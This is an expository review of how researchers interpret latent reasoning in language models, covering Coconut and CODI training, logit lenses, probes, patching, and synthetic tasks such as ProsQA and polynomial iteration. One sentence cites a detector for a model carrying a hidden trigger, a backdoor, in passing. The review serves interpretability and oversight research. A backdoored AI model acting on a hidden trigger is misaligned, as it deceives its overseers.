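# Testing interpretations of latent reasoning on tasks with known intermediate steps

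## What latent reasoning is and how researchers try to read it

In latent reasoning, a language model represents the steps between a question and its answer as internal vectors instead of written words. This is faster than writing the steps out, but it leaves no text to check. People use written reasoning to judge how far to trust an output. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, call written reasoning an important signal for this purpose, even though the written steps do not always match what the model computes. Since 2024, several groups have studied whether people can read the vectors directly. Much of this work uses small models and computer-generated puzzles, because the program that generates a puzzle also determines its correct steps.

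### From written steps to latent thoughts

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, where each position can draw on the positions before it. At the top of the stack sits one hidden vector per position. An output layer turns the hidden vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. With E for the embedding lookup, F for the stack of layers, W for the output layer and softmax for the function that turns scores into probabilities, one turn of the loop is:

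hₜ = F(E(x₁), …, E(xₜ)), and the next-token probabilities are softmax(W hₜ).

An explicit chain of thought uses the same loop. Researchers train or prompt the model to write its reasoning steps before the answer, and each written token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so a calculation too long for one pass through the layers can spread over many. Only the token's identity returns to the bottom of the stack, which is much less information than a hidden vector can hold. In GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model in many of these experiments, each hidden vector has 768 numbers.

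A latent reasoning model skips the choice of a token and takes the hidden vector itself as the next input. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a general form that comes to this:

hₜ₊₁ = F(E(x₁), …, E(xₜ), g(hₜ)).

Here g either leaves the vector unchanged or passes it through a small trained network. The vector fed around this loop is called a latent thought (also "latent token" or "continuous thought"). A special marker after the question starts the loop and another ends it, after which the model writes its answer as usual. Researchers usually set a fixed number of latent thoughts, often six. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 took 0.062 seconds per school arithmetic problem with latent thoughts and 0.17 seconds with written steps.

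### How Coconut and CODI train the vectors

Nobody can write down the correct vector for a reasoning step, so there is no target to train towards. The two dominant methods in this literature get around this by starting from written solutions.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which replaces written steps with latent thoughts one stage at a time. The paper also introduced ProsQA, a generated task about invented categories. One question gives 23 statements, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Tom is a dumpus", and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The written solution has three steps: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus.

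At the start of training, the model learns to write all three steps and the answer. In stage one, the researchers replace "Tom is a terpus" with a latent thought, and the model must still write the other two sentences and the answer. Stage two replaces the second sentence as well. By stage three, no written steps remain for this question, but training continues to stage six because the longest ProsQA solutions have six steps. For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues used two latent thoughts per written step, ran three such stages, and then removed any remaining written steps.

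The training loss covers only the text that comes after the latent thoughts. Training therefore shapes a latent thought to help the model predict later steps, and Hao and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't train it to compress the sentence it replaced. Someone interpreting the second latent thought, which replaced "every terpus is a brimpus", can't assume it holds that fact. Training in stages accounts for much of Coconut's accuracy. On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic word problems, Coconut answered 34.1% correctly. A model that went straight to the final stage answered 14.4% correctly, slightly below the 16.5% of a model with no reasoning steps.

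CODI, the method of Shen and colleagues, has no stages. One network learns two modes at once. In teacher mode it reads the question, writes the steps, writes "The answer is:" and then answers. In student mode it produces six latent thoughts where the written steps would be. Each mode has its own loss for getting its text right. A further loss ties them together at one position, the colon just before the answer, where training pulls the student's hidden vectors towards the teacher's at every layer:

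matching loss = (1/M) · Σ |tₗ − sₗ|,

with M the number of layers, and tₗ and sₗ the teacher's and student's vectors at layer l. The gradient from this term flows only into the student, so the teacher's vectors do not drift to meet it.

Shen and colleagues justify matching at the colon by arguing that written steps shift the hidden vector there, so a student that reproduces the shifted vector has absorbed the steps' effect. Their derivation drops the softmax from the attention formula, so it motivates the loss more than it proves that the loss must work. The experiments give the loss better support. Using GPT-2 trained on GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged set of problems with solutions written as short equations, CODI reached 43.7% on GSM8k, compared with 44.1% for a model that writes its steps. Without the matching loss, CODI fell to 24.5%.

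Shen and colleagues leave the last equation of a written solution out of the teacher's text because it usually contains the answer. A teacher that sees it may simply copy the number to the colon, leaving no trace of the earlier reasoning in the vectors that the student has to match. In another check, the researchers put the equation back, and accuracy dropped to 31.7%.

CODI also puts a small two-layer network between each hidden vector and the next input (the g in the formula above), whereas Coconut feeds the vector back unchanged. In both methods, supervision reaches the latent thoughts only through what comes after them. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes both as weakly supervised, in contrast to methods such as SIM-CoT, which adds a loss for reconstructing each written step from its latent thought.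 If a Coconut or CODI vector turns out to hold a recognisable step, the model learned that arrangement without being directly trained to, and might equally have learned a different one.

### Four ways to examine a latent thought

The logit lens takes the least work of these methods. It passes an internal vector through the model's own output layer and lists the words that score highest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example in which Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. In a Coconut model, the top-ranked entries at three latent positions were, in order, 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the total. This shows that the vectors point towards certain words in the model's output vocabulary, but not that the model went on to add 30 and 40. A list of nonsense also proves little, since a network could store the same number in a direction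 that the output layer does not translate into a word. Numbers that the vocabulary splits into several tokens are also hard to read this way. In CODI, the lens reads the hidden vector before the small network transforms it, so it misses the version that the next pass receives.

Researchers use a linear probe to answer a narrower question, and it needs more data. They collect latent thoughts from thousands of puzzles, label each one with a known value (say, the category two steps from Tom), and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. Alain and Bengio (2016) set out the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers train the probe separately, without changing the model, and its accuracy on new examples measures how well a linear rule can separate the labels. High accuracy means that a linear rule can extract the information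 from the vector, but the model itself may never do so.

Low accuracy from a linear probe does not necessarily mean that the network lacks the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. However, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports the concern that a more complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use.

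Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that lenses and probes mainly reveal what one can decode from a vector, not whether the model uses it. For some purposes, such as detection, decoding is enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues cite a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with a hidden trigger. The detector used a single direction in the model's internal vectors and scored over 99% on a measure where 50% is chance. A claim about how a model reasons also needs evidence that the model uses the decoded information.

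Ablation means overwriting a vector with zeros, or with its average over many examples, and checking how the answer changes. If the answer becomes wrong, something at that position mattered, but it might have been only a signal that the answer should be a number rather than the intermediate value. The replacement vector may also be unlike anything the model encountered in training, in which case the error is weak evidence of how the model normally works. A correct answer doesn't prove that the original vector was unused, because other components may compensate for its loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup components that take over when the usual ones fail, in one study making up for about 70% of the lost effect.

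Activation patching replaces a vector with one from another run, which is more informative than replacing it with zeros. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, gives an example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one internal vector copied in from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts, at least in this context.

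Such a test can detect only what differs between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model keeps track of the language, while copying from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. They also distinguish two directions of copying. Putting a vector from a good run into a spoiled one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs the vector that was replaced. The results can differ, for example when the behaviour requires two components, because repairing only one doesn't restore it but spoiling either one harms it.

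One of their warnings is especially relevant to latent thoughts. A component late in the chain already contains the results of earlier steps, so copying it can restore the answer even if the important computation happened before it. The sixth latent thought, for example, comes after the whole question and five other thoughts. If copying it changes the answer, the result may have been computed in an earlier step and passed along.

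### Why ordinary text makes a poor test

To check the results of any of the four tools, researchers need something to compare them with. Suppose a logit lens applied to a question about a news story returns "minister", "Tuesday" and "because". Nobody has a list of the intermediate steps that the question required, so researchers cannot tell whether the reading succeeded. They cannot use the model's written reasoning as a reference either, because it does not always match the computation.

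Arithmetic word problems have the same trouble in a milder form. In one problem from Hao and colleagues' paper, John lets his grass grow from 2 inches to 4 at half an inch a month, then pays $100 to have it cut back to 2. The task is to find how much he pays per year. The steps in the official solution are 2 inches of growth per cut, 4 months between cuts, 3 cuts a year and $300. A solver could instead compute 6 inches of growth a year and divide by 2, or spread the $100 over four months and multiply $25 by twelve. A latent thought that decodes to 6 or 25 would then count as a miss even though it is a valid step, and one that decodes to 2 or 4 would count as a hit even though the model may only have copied the number from the question. After Dilgren and Wiegreffe added known alternative solutions to GSM8k-Aug, they had between one and ten valid traces per problem, with a median of five, and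 no guarantee that the list was complete.

In ProsQA, the rules of the puzzle determine which intermediate steps are valid. A program builds a graph of categories, with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links, and writes it out as sentences. The same program can list every route from Tom to lempus, so a researcher can check any decoded word against that list. Sometimes there is more than one route. Tom's question, for example, also allows a longer one that goes from terpus through gerpus to brimpus.

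### Three meanings of "ground truth"

"Ground truth" can mean the right answer, the correct intermediate steps, or the computation that the model performs. For Tom's question, the right answer is "lempus", and the correct intermediate steps on the shortest route are "terpus" and "brimpus". The generator supplies the answer and the steps for any number of puzzles, but not the computation, which depends on what the model learned in training.

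A probe might read the correct second category from the second latent thought on almost every puzzle because the model is following the links from Tom one at a time. But the model could also have worked backwards from "lempus" while processing the question, before the first latent thought existed. Or it could have learned a shortcut, using some regularity in how the generator builds puzzles to find the answer, with the category's name left in the vector as a by-product. The probe's accuracy would be the same in all three cases. The best-known claims in this field, that latent thoughts carry out a breadth-first search through a graph or serve as a scratchpad for arithmetic, relied heavily on this kind of reading. The by-product explanation is plausible because both Cui and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found models that answer ProsQA questions about as well without any latent thoughts.

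Aswal and colleagues ask for two further kinds of evidence before concluding that a model's computation follows the steps of the task. One is a matched control, a model trained in the same way except for the feature that is supposed to explain the result. If the control shows the same pattern, that feature does not produce it. The other is an intervention with a predicted result. If the model really uses "brimpus" at the second latent thought, then swapping in the vector from a puzzle with a different second category should change the answer to the one that follows from the new category. Even a successful swap may not settle the question because, as Aswal and colleagues accept, more than one explanation can fit the same intervention results.

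## Choosing a task whose correct steps are known

Researchers who test readings of latent thoughts mostly use four kinds of puzzle: searching a graph, following a chain of deductions, doing arithmetic, or tracking a changing state. The program that generates the puzzle may label a step with one node, a set of nodes, a number or an arrangement of objects, and the type of label affects how much a successful reading can show.

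### Graph search

One example task uses a graph with six links: r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, d→t and u→v. A link from r to b means that r is a b, and the question is "is r a t or a v?" The only route from r to either option is r→b→d→t, so the answer is t. Node v can be reached only from u, and no route leads from r to u.

A program can label each step with the next node on the route, which gives b, then d, then t. Or it can label each step with a frontier, the whole set of nodes that r reaches after that many links. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, define frontiers one from the next:

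F₀ = {r}, and Fₖ₊₁ = every node y that has a link x→y from some x in Fₖ.

Here the frontiers are {a, b}, {c, d} and {t}. At step two the route label is only d, but the frontier also contains c, a dead end that a solver following the correct route would never visit. If a latent thought scores c and d about equally, that fits a search that explores both branches better than one that follows a single branch.

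In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) sort the nodes at each step into the correct next node, wrong neighbours, the target and others. At step one of the small graph, b is the correct next node, a is a wrong neighbour, t is the target, and u and v are others. At step three, the correct next node is the target, so reading out t at that step can't distinguish a model that has just arrived at t from one that has encoded the answer since it processed the question.

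ProsQA has the same form on a larger scale, with 17,886 puzzles for training, 300 for validation and 500 for testing. Hao and colleagues' program starts with two nodes, one for the person in the question and one for a rival starting point (the role of u above). It then adds nodes one at a time, drawing each node's number of parents from a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5 and favouring deeper nodes as parents to make routes longer. In 35% of cases the new node cannot descend from the rival, in another 35% it cannot descend from the person, and otherwise any existing node can be a parent. The right option is an end node that descends only from the person, the wrong option is one that descends only from the rival, and the program shuffles their order in the question. Hao and colleagues kept the two sets of descendants apart and balanced their sizes to prevent shortcuts, but Cheng and Zhang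 found that graphs built this way still contain cues in how many links each node has.

The shortest route in a ProsQA puzzle averages 3.8 links, and there are 1.6 shortest routes on average, but the written solution gives only one. For example, adding a link a→d to the small graph leaves the frontiers unchanged but makes the route r, a, d, t as short as r, b, d, t. Now a is as good a first step as b, and a program that recorded only b would mark a correct reading as an error.

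Labeling frontiers requires deciding whether a node can appear in more than one. In Tom's question from the previous section, brimpus is two links from Tom through terpus, and three if the route also goes through gerpus. Under Cheng and Zhang's definition, it belongs to both the second and third frontiers. A textbook breadth-first search would list it once, at the shorter distance.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more formal version of the task, without English sentences. Each node is one token, and each link is three tokens: the source, the target and an end marker. The two candidates and the starting node follow the links, and exactly one candidate is reachable from the starting node. The six-link graph above takes 24 tokens in this format.

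### Deduction chains

PrOntoQA requires less search. In an example from Hao and colleagues, Stella is a zumpus, and the statements lead from zumpus to gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus, and finally to the property "floral". Side branches such as "Rompuses are wumpuses" lead away from the answer. The question is whether "Stella is not floral" is true or false, and the answer is false. Each label is a category, except the last, which is a property. The data set has 9,000 training, 200 validation and 800 test items, and every item takes six steps.

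Someone reasoning forward from Stella has to take the categories in this order, but a solver could also start at "floral" and work back. The last step is easier to interpret in PrOntoQA than in ProsQA, where the final node is also the answer. Here the final step is "floral" and the answer is "False", so a decoder can tell the two apart. The constant length makes it easy to match six latent thoughts to six steps, but it also means the test items don't test whether the model could handle a seventh step.

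### Arithmetic

GSM8k-Aug has 385,620 training problems, 500 for validation and 1,319 for testing. Each solution has between one and eight equations, and the label for each step is the number its equation produces. The order of the steps is only partly fixed. In Carmen's problem from the previous section, the solver can work out the crosswords or the sudokus first, but the total has to come last.

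Polynomial iteration is arithmetic without that freedom. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, took the task from earlier work on written reasoning and used it to study CODI. The puzzle is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, and so on, and the rule is:

s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + b (mod m),

where "mod m" means keeping the remainder after division by m. Liang and Pan mostly used m = 50 and b = 1, with 2,500 examples for each length of list. (The choice of m also changes how much each step forgets.) For the list 7, 9, 12, the first state is 7. The second is 7 · 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the third is 14 · 12 + 1 = 169, which leaves 19. The answer is 19 and the one real intermediate step is 14, since the first state only copies the first input. Unlike the 2 and the 4 in the problem about John's lawn, 14 does not appear in the question, so the model can't have copied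 it from there.

A solver can combine the second and third inputs before using the first, although Liang and Pan call the task "strictly sequential" and the generator does compute the states in order. Together, the two inputs turn any state s into 12(9s + 1) + 1 = 108s + 13, which is 8s + 13 modulo 50. With s = 7, this gives 69, which reduces to 19. That is the correct answer, and the solver never computed the second state, 14. A model that worked this way could fail every test for the second state and still answer every question correctly.

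### State tracking

In state-tracking puzzles, a sequence of actions changes a situation and the solver reports the final state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed set of objects. For example, if three objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, then swapping the last two gives BCA, and swapping the first two again gives CBA. These three arrangements are the step labels.

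The order of the swaps matters, because doing the second before the first gives CAB after two steps instead of BCA. But a solver may combine swaps. The last two together move the final object to the front, and applying that rule to BAC gives CBA without passing through BCA. The intermediate result is then a rule for rearranging objects, which a researcher who probes only for arrangements would miss.

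Each arrangement also has a parity, which is odd or even according to the number of swaps needed to reach it. In the example, the parities are odd, even and odd. Li and colleagues labelled both parity and the full arrangement and trained a separate probe for each, because parity is easy to compute and rules out half of the possible answers. A claim that a vector "contains the state" therefore needs evidence that the vector contains more than the parity.

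Li and colleagues explain that one can translate many other state-tracking problems, including the simulation of finite automata, into permutation puzzles with five or more objects. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile and a push locks it. If the turnstile starts locked and receives push, coin, coin, push, the labels are locked, unlocked, unlocked, locked. Three objects are enough for an illustration but make a weaker test than five, because a circuit of constant depth can combine any number of three-object permutations. For five objects, theorists expect the required depth to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

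Liang and Pan built a general version whose generator fixes a set of numbered states and a library of functions between them. Each puzzle gives a starting state and a list of functions to apply, and each label is a state number. This format covers finite automata and polynomial iteration, but not tasks with unlimited memory or random outcomes.

The permutation results may not fully carry over to models with latent thoughts. Li and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to output the state after every action. Because each intermediate state was a training target, finding it inside the model is less surprising than finding it in a Coconut or CODI vector.

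### How the choice of task limits what a reading shows

| Task | Label for a step | Valid routes | Order of work | Chance of guessing the answer | One token per label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | A node or a frontier | Sometimes several | Branches can run in parallel | 1 in 2 | No, unless the vocabulary is rebuilt |
| PrOntoQA | A category, then a property | One main chain with side branches | Serial, from either end | 1 in 2 | No, unless the vocabulary is rebuilt |
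| GSM8k-Aug | A number | Often several | Partly free | No fixed value | For some numbers |
| Polynomial iteration (m = 50) | A number from 0 to 49 | One sequence of states | Serial, but steps can be grouped | About 1 in 50 | Yes |
| Permutations | An arrangement | One sequence of states | Serial, but steps can be grouped | 1 in 6 for three objects, 1 in 120 for five | If each arrangement has its own token |

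When a puzzle has several valid routes, researchers can accept all of them, but that makes accidental hits more common. Tom's puzzle mentions 15 categories, and four of them (fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus) are two links from Tom. A category picked at random is in this frontier 27% of the time and is brimpus, the one on the shortest route, 7% of the time. Hit rates for frontiers should therefore be compared with a higher baseline than hit rates for single nodes.

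Testing claims about superposition, where one latent thought holds several candidate next steps, requires a task with branches. Polynomial iteration has only one correct state at each step, so even a perfect interpretation of a model's thoughts on that task can't show whether the model can search in parallel. Graph search has branches but no fixed order of work, so finding nodes b, d and t in successive thoughts doesn't show that the model walked the graph one step at a time.

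Interventions are hard to interpret when a question has only two possible answers. If a researcher overwrites a latent thought in the small graph and the answer changes from t to v, the new vector may have carried the information for v, or it may have disrupted the computation and left the model to guess, with v as the only other option. Polynomial iteration allows a much more specific prediction. Suppose the researcher replaces the vector for the second state, 14, with one from a run in which that state was 20. If the model applies the rule to the new state, the answer should become 20 · 12 + 1 = 241, which leaves 41. Random damage to the computation would rarely produce that answer.

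The nominal chance level can also be misleading. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, and it scored 94.5% with its latent thoughts and 13.8% without them. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%. Without its latent thoughts, the model must have been outputting other nodes or systematically choosing the wrong option, so the 13.8% does not measure how much information it still had about the correct option.

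For polynomial iteration, Liang and Pan give chance accuracy as 1 in 50, but the states are not equally common. With two inputs drawn uniformly from 1 to 49, the second state is 11 for 120 of the 2,401 possible pairs, so a probe that always predicted 11 would be right 5% of the time. This higher baseline hardly matters for a probe with accuracy near 100%, but it would for one at 8%.

The last property, whether a label fits in one token, determines which tools work. GPT-2's vocabulary splits ProsQA's invented names into pieces, so Hao and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the pieces to score a name. A plain logit lens scores only one piece, so it can't separate two names that begin with the same piece. Numbers cause a similar problem. For one of their methods, Dilgren and Wiegreffe needed problems whose numbers were all single tokens and all different, and only 460 of the 1,319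 GSM8k-Aug test problems qualified. That method's results cover only those 460, which may not be typical of the rest.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe wanted the numbers to differ from step to step because a repeated label doesn't identify its step. Labels drawn from a small set repeat often. If three objects start in the order ABC, making the same swap twice restores that order, so a vector that decodes to ABC could represent either the starting order or the order after the second step. A route through a ProsQA graph never visits a node twice, because the graph has no loops.

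A vocabulary built for the task solves the token problem, but a pretrained model has no useful embeddings for new symbols. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave their small models a 40-symbol vocabulary and trained them from scratch on a simpler version of the puzzle, while their pretrained models worked on the original English sentences. When the two groups behave differently, the cause could be the pretraining, the vocabulary or the easier puzzle.

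## Listing the algorithms that could produce the right answer

The six-link graph from the previous section has the links r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, d→t and u→v, and the question is whether r is a t or a v. One solver could expand every branch from r at the same time. Another could go from r to b, d and t without visiting any other node. A third could start at t and trace the links back to r. All three visit b and d and answer t, so decoding b doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers therefore need to list the rival algorithms before decoding anything and look for points where their predictions differ.

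### Searching every branch at once

Zhu and colleagues worked out by hand how a two-layer transformer could solve graph search with latent thoughts. In their construction, the k-th thought is a sum of node embeddings:

zₖ = (1/√|Rₖ|) · Σ E(x), summed over every node x in Rₖ.

Rₖ is the set of nodes reachable from r in k steps or fewer, and |Rₖ| is the number of nodes in it. Rₖ is larger than the frontier because it also includes nodes from earlier steps. In the small graph, R₁ is {r, a, b}, R₂ is {r, a, b, c, d}, and R₃ adds t. The embeddings all have length one and are at right angles to each other, so decoding is easy. The dot product of z₂ with a node's embedding is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for each of the five nodes in R₂ and zero for t, u and v.

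The first layer only copies information, using attention to put each link's source and target in separate blocks of coordinates on the link's end marker. The marker for b→d holds b in one block and d in another. In the second layer, a marker gets a high attention score if its source is one of the nodes in the current thought, and the layer adds that marker's target to the thought.

Suppose the current thought is z₁, which holds r, a and b. The markers for r→a, r→b, a→c and b→d match, so the layer adds a, b, c and d. The other two markers don't match, but attention scores are never exactly zero, so the layer also adds small amounts of t and v. The weights are also uneven, since a and b were already present. A feed-forward step fixes both problems by setting each node's weight to zero if it is below a threshold and to one otherwise. The result, rescaled to length one, is z₂. One more pass adds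 t and produces z₃. The model then compares z₃ with the two candidates and outputs t, because z₃ contains t but not v.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a single set of weights can do this for every directed graph up to a chosen size, provided the puzzles use the token format from the previous section and the input length is capped. The model needs enough latent thoughts to cover the graph's diameter, D, which is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes (three links in the small graph). Its vectors must also be wide enough to give every token a direction perpendicular to all the others. GPT-2's vectors, with 768 numbers each, are too narrow to do this for its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that nearly perpendicular directions would work in practice. They proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

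The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps, published by Merrill and Sabharwal in 2023, takes a number of steps that grows with n², where n is the number of nodes. D is always smaller than n, so latent thoughts appear to need far fewer steps, though nobody has shown that written reasoning needs that many. Zhu and colleagues leave proving a lower bound to future work. They argue that the gap is real because a written token commits the model to one branch, so the model must either choose correctly or backtrack. In their experiments on ProsQA puzzles of three or four steps, a two-layer model with latent thoughts was almost always right, while a twelve-layer model that wrote out its steps was right 83% of the time.

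At every step, the construction gives a and b equal weight, and gives d and the dead end c equal weight. It never works out a route, so if a latent thought gives d more weight than c, the model is doing something the construction doesn't include.

The two-layer model that Zhu and colleagues trained did favour the route. They measured the attention from each latent thought to different links. At the second step, the average score was 0.03 for links whose source was still out of reach, 1.00 for links leading out of the newest nodes, and 1.72 for links on the route given in training. By the fourth step, the scores were 0.12, 0.61 and 2.23, so the model had moved much closer to following a single path. A variant trained on randomly chosen frontier nodes ended up with a similar pattern, so training on the route may not explain the preference.

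### How training could produce a superposition

Coconut's training data give one route per puzzle, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep the other branches. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, studied this mathematically in a simplified model. They removed the softmax from attention and assumed that the first layer already copies links correctly and that the current thought already holds every node reached so far. Because they averaged over all ways of relabelling the nodes, they could use one number, μ, to describe how strongly a thought attends to links that start from the nodes it holds.

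With λ for a node's weight in the current thought, its weight in the next one is:

new weight of x = λₓ (zero if x is not there yet) + μ · (sum of λ over nodes in the thought that link to x).

At μ = 0 the search goes nowhere. With any positive μ, the next thought covers exactly the nodes within one more step. Under the Coconut loss, which raises the probability of the next node on the training route, μ changes at a rate proportional to

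(links into the correct next node) − (average links into a node, weighted by the model's current probabilities),

counting only links that come from nodes already in the thought. If some other node has more of these links than the correct one, the two terms eventually balance and μ settles at a finite value. If no node has more, μ grows without limit.

The small graph is a case of unlimited growth. From {r, a, b}, the correct next node is d, which has one incoming link, and no node has more than one. The growth does no harm here because c and d stay tied. Adding a link b→c leaves the frontiers the same but gives c two incoming links, while d still has one. Solving the balance equation for this new graph gives μ ≈ 1.36, at which c gets 24% of the probability and d gets 11%. At μ = 10, c, which is a dead end, would get over 98% and d about 0.3%.

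Zhu and colleagues conclude that a bounded μ lets the model use the links without relying entirely on the most connected node. The example also shows a limit of the theory, because c has twice the weight of d in the simplified model's next thought whatever the value of μ. The lopsided result appears only in the output probabilities, or in a real model whose attention uses a softmax.

They also analysed a loss that accepts any reachable node, and found that μ then grows without limit. The earlier experiment, in which training on random frontier nodes worked well, used a different loss, though both papers call the method Coconut-BFS (for breadth-first search). With random targets, the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the frontier. The later version adds up the probability of all reachable nodes, so putting all the probability on c does not increase the loss.

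To test the prediction, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model that reached 96.2% accuracy, and used the gap in attention scores between frontier links and all others as a stand-in for μ. Under the Coconut loss, the gap rose for about 125 epochs and levelled off at a value of around 60. Under a version of the reachable-node loss, it kept rising. The model also attended to the right links at the third and fourth thoughts before it had trained on more than two thoughts. These results support the prediction about growth, but the gap doesn't measure how evenly the model divides its attention among the frontier links, which is what superposition requires. Researchers dispute whether trained models show superposition at all, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of it only in models trained from scratch.

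In the analysis, a node's score for the final answer can get one boost for being in the last thought and another for being a candidate. In the small graph, t gets both, v gets only the second, and a, b, c and d get only the first. According to the theory, both boosts grow forever, but in the experiment they levelled off after about five epochs. With some settings and random seeds, the candidate boost also travelled through token positions other than those in the construction, so models that use the same algorithm can store its parts in different places.

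### Following one path, or working back from the goal

A solver that follows one path produces b, d and t in successive thoughts. The first step is hard because a and b are both one link from r, and nothing about those two links shows which one leads to t. To choose b reliably, the model has to look further ahead, which means doing most of the search before it chooses. If a latent thought contains only b, the model probably did that search earlier.

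One way to look ahead is to start from the goal. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found this method in an ordinary transformer without latent thoughts, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, which predates Coconut. They trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. Given a tree's links, a goal and the root, the model wrote out the path from root to goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of unseen trees.

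The first layer copies each link's source onto its target, much as in the superposition construction, and copies the goal to the last position. Each later layer finds the link that ends at the current node and fetches that link's source, which moves the search one level up the tree. On the small graph, the last position would hold t, then d, then b, and then r after three moves. The model can then write b as the next node. Since the first layer only copies, a model with L layers can climb L − 1 links, or five in this case.

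In a tree, searching backwards from the goal is much easier than searching forwards, because a node can have several children but only one parent, so a backward search never branches. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this in written reasoning, with a model that first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it. The advantage is smaller in ProsQA graphs, where a category can have several parents and a backward search can also branch.

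Brinkmann and colleagues tested the backward account with causal scrubbing, a strict kind of activation patching. If the attention head in layer 3 fetches the node two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between trees that have the same node in that position. They made such swaps for each head, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links.

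The account failed on longer paths, where the model also traced partial paths from other nodes, stored them at positions it didn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joined them at the end. Overwriting those positions had no effect on paths of up to four links, little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. As a fallback, the model favoured children of the current node that weren't dead ends. The network thus used three methods depending on path length, and tests on short paths alone would have revealed only one. Brinkmann and colleagues' analysis is limited to prompts that listed the links from the leaves upward.

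A latent reasoning model could chain backward one link per thought, so that its thoughts decode to d, b and r. A researcher who accepts any node on the route at any position would then mistake this backward search for a forward one.

It could also finish before the first latent thought. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so if it followed one link per layer after the first, it could follow eleven links, and the longest ProsQA solutions have six. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the models might search while they process the prompt. If the search finishes this early, t should dominate every latent thought. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues saw this pattern in a Coconut model fine-tuned from GPT-2. In a model that wrote its steps, the correct next node dominated early on and the target dominated only at the end. As with Tom's question, a shortcut would also make t dominate every latent thought.

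### Two ways to combine a sequence of swaps

Before examining any model, Li and colleagues listed four candidate algorithms for state tracking and worked out what probing and patching results each should produce. As an example of the task, if three objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

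A sequential solver computes these one at a time. In an ordinary transformer, this takes one layer per action, so a twelve-layer model would run out of layers long before the end of the 100-action sequences in the experiments.

An associative scan needs far fewer layers because it combines neighbouring actions before applying them. In the first layer, the model merges the first two swaps into one rule, "move the first object to the end", and merges the last two into the same rule. In the second layer, it combines the two rules, which takes ABC to BCA and then to CAB. The model can therefore compute the answer at the final position without using the third arrangement, CBA. Each layer doubles the number of actions covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions.

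A parity-first solver starts by working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Four swaps make an even arrangement, so the answer must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The model can compute this parity in a few early layers, whatever the length of the sequence, and it then uses something like an associative scan to choose among the three.

The fourth candidate works only for three objects. It computes the whole answer in a fixed number of layers by keeping two counts, one of swaps and one of rotations.

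Li and colleagues mostly started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. They found signs of the associative scan in some models and of the parity-first method in others, for both three and five objects, but no evidence of the sequential or fixed-depth methods. The lack of a sequential solver in their models is weak evidence about Coconut or CODI, because latent thoughts give a model extra passes through its layers, which could let it handle one action per thought.

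Probes distinguished the two methods that Li and colleagues found. In both types of model, the accuracy of a probe for the arrangement rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the span. In parity-first models, a second probe could read parity from the early or middle layers. At about the second layer of such a model, the arrangement probe gave the correct arrangement of three objects a probability of one third, as expected from knowing only the parity. In associative models, a linear probe could read parity only at the last layer or not at all.

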